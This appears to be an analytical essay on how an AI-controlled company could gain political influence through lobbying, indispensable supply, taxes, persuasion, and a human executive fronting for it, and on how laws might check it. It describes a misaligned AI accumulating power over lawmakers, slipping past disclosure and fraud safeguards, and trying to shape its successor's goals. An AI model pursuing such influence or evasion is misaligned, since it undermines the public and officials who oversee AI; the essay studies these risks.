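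An AI-controlled company would most obviously lack employees. Jobs won Boeing a hearing in Congress and protected NASA's Space Launch System. An AI-controlled company could hire people just for their political value, but 2,000 unneeded workers at $100,000 each would cost $200 million a year, nearly as much as crypto and AI super PACs spent on the midterms. Paying taxes might be a cheaper substitute, since Delaware's officials already carefully protect the state's revenue from company taxes and fees.

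An AI-controlled company seems most likely to gain influence as a supplier that an agency depends on, because the agency mainly cares whether the service works. But it would have less influence if the agency could easily switch suppliers. The Pentagon could turn to OpenAI within hours of quarrelling with Anthropic, whereas SpaceX had almost no American rivals for several years. An AI-controlled company would therefore need a product that others could not quickly copy, and another company's AI might be good at copying it.

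An AI-controlled company could use fear to influence officials only by lawful means. Colombia's cartels had gunmen, but an AI would have to recruit its own, which would expose it to informants and the police. It could lawfully pay for attack ads, file lawsuits or threaten to move its business to another state. Human-run companies already do all of this, and officials often resist.

### Can persuasion replace money?

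If AI is persuasive enough, an AI-controlled company might not need to spend much on politics. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 7,000 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The table compares the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

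| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI seems to have won by saying more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell them apart.

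In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, doubts that we can learn much about real donations from decisions about fractions of a pound.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

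These participants had agreed to a conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion on people who didn't know it was happening. They assigned 3,160 people to chatbots for eight weeks. One version quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. It moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

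A one-point shift could still decide a close election if a chatbot had tens of millions of users. But few companies have such a chatbot, and a company that used one to sway voters would risk a scandal.

Open persuasion has the opposite problem, because most people won't sit through it. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that one campaign in the 2026 midterms found that only 1.7 percent of the voters its chatbot texted replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, texting a million voters would keep 1,700 to 3,400 of them engaged that long. If they were moved as much as the participants in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, about 360 to 710 would change sides on one policy, and most of those would probably change back within a year.

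Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for about 90 percent of the AI-generated ads in the midterms and still did worse than the polls predicted. This is weak evidence, because the national mood could easily have hidden a small effect, and AI-generated ads don't test how well AI persuades people in conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports survey experiments with 19,145 people in which language models were more persuasive than standard campaign ads. But television ads reach people who would never answer a text.

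Persuasion therefore seems to complement money more than replace it. To change a technical rule, a company may need to convince ten officials rather than ten million voters, but it first has to get them to listen. The CREDO experiment suggests that money could get an AI-controlled company's representative a meeting, and the AI could prepare every answer. However, none of the AI persuasion experiments tested officials, who also hear from the other side and answer to voters.

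The AI's arguments could also be honest. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that most persuasion works by showing people that something is in their interest, and that AI could become extremely good at finding actions that benefit both sides. Lobbyists already do this when they bring a senator a popular amendment that also helps their client. It would be hard to object to any one of these deals, even if together they gave an AI-controlled company a lot of influence.

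AI can change people's minds and also get them to act, according to *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026). An AI-controlled company could try to recruit real supporters to write to regulators. This would be lawful, unlike the fake comments in the fight over net neutrality.

### Why an AI might do as well as a human company, or better

A human executive fronting for the AI would remove many of the legal obstacles. The law requires a human to sign certain forms, but the signer seldom has to be the one who made the decision. Unlike FTX's straw donors, an executive who signs truthful statements and takes an AI's advice on lobbying usually breaks no law. The executive could go to meetings and testify to Congress. But an executive with legal control of the bank account could also ignore the AI's instructions or keep the money, and the AI could not sue.

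Patience could be another advantage for an AI. SpaceX needed 14 years to win its first military launch contract open to competition, and an AI has no career to advance while it waits. But developers now replace their models every few months. A misaligned AI that expected a successor with different goals would have a reason to hurry, unless it could influence its successor's goals.

Cheap expert work would make minor laws worth lobbying over. Suppose a good lobbying effort raises a provision's chance of passing by 0.1 of a percentage point. If the effort costs $200,000, it pays for itself only when the provision is worth at least $200 million to the company. If AI cut the cost to $2,000, a provision worth $2 million would be enough. There are many more provisions of that size, and few people watch them closely. Charities and citizens' groups would get the same cheap help. Nay thought this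 could spread some kinds of influence more widely, but the groups would have to notice a provision before they could lobby on it.

Lawful conduct would also keep the company out of trouble with banks, auditors and prosecutors, who look for stolen money, false statements and hidden owners. An honest business has no hidden shortfall in its accounts, as FTX did. Safeguards designed to detect hacking or fraud by an AI would not normally flag an ordinary contribution to a super PAC.

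### Why it might do worse

Congress could require companies to disclose whether a human or an AI makes their political decisions. Nay asked in 2023 how lobbying disclosure law should change for AI, but current law still does not require this disclosure. A rule would work best if it made companies name the person who approved each decision, because that person could then be questioned under oath. But someone who approves 500 recommendations a day without reading them could truthfully claim to have approved every one. Disclosure also has little effect unless someone acts on it. Museums, for example, kept the Sackler name for years after Purdue's first guilty plea.

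It is unclear whether the public would punish such a company. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine that a campaign's chatbot or a human campaigner had contacted them, and reported a penalty for using AI. But people who dislike being contacted by AI may still accept what it says. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which labeling a policy message as AI-written made it no less persuasive. Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* (2025) reports that participants were more open to opposing views when they thought an argument came from AI, because they saw AI as more objective.

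None of these studies covered a company controlled by an AI, which would probably alarm people more than a chatbot does. Voters' hostility to AI in the 2026 elections suggests that politicians could gain by attacking such a company. Distrust would therefore most limit influence that the public can see, such as campaign spending, and least limit a quiet technical comment to an agency.

Rival companies would also resist, and they would have capable AIs of their own. In the Bores primary, Leading the Future faced an opponent with about twice as much money. A rival's AI could also search an opponent's filings for mistakes much faster than a journalist could. But rivals cooperate when they want the same thing. More than fifty multinationals lobbied together for the 2004 tax holiday, and AI-controlled companies would all want to keep their right to exist.

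Political spending also brings results slowly and unreliably. Even the crypto industry has won only one of the two big laws it wanted. An AI that cared only about growing its business might do better to spend the money on computing power, at least until a law threatened the business.

The most direct check would be for Congress or a state to forbid AI-controlled companies, limit what they own or require a human to approve large payments. Kulveit and colleagues propose restrictions on AI ownership but expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more profit a restriction costs companies, the more reason they have to evade it, and a country that imposes it alone may fall behind. Banning AI-controlled companies would be fairly easy while they were small and unpopular, but much harder once they paid a large share of a state's taxes or ran a system that the military needed.

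### Property without politics

Lawmakers might instead let AIs get rich but keep them out of politics. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who later helped design the A-corp, proposed giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts, but not political rights. They hoped AIs with something to gain from trade would have less reason to fight humans.

Denying AIs the vote would do little to keep AI wealth out of politics, because companies can't vote either. Boeing, Coinbase and SpaceX gained their influence through lobbying, donations, expertise and products. To make a difference, lawmakers would have to ban AI-controlled companies from at least some of these activities.

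Foreign nationals can own American property and make contracts, but they can't spend money on American elections. Congress could try to apply the same ban to AIs. The ban would have to survive a challenge under *Citizens United*, which protects corporate speech partly for the sake of its listeners. It would also need to cover people whom an AI pays. The ban on contributions by federal contractors, for example, covered SpaceX but left Elon Musk free to give.

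Lobbying is harder to restrict. The foreign ban does not cover it, and the First Amendment protects the right to petition the government. Lawmakers also benefit from hearing how a bill would affect a business, even one that an AI controls. A rule that only humans may contact officials would be simpler to enforce, but the company could hire human lobbyists.

No such ban would affect influence that comes from the business itself. An agency would still depend on a supplier it could not replace, and a state would still need the company's taxes. Kulveit and colleagues' argument applies fully here, since politicians would have reason to protect a rich AI-controlled company even if it had never spent money on politics.

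Under the proposal, property gives an AI a reason to cooperate only if the AI expects to keep it. Without political rights, the AI would depend on lawmakers who could take its property after one bad election, so it would have a strong motive to influence them by whatever means it had. Lawmakers could reassure it by making its property rights very hard to repeal, perhaps through a constitutional amendment, but they would then give up the easiest way to limit its power later.
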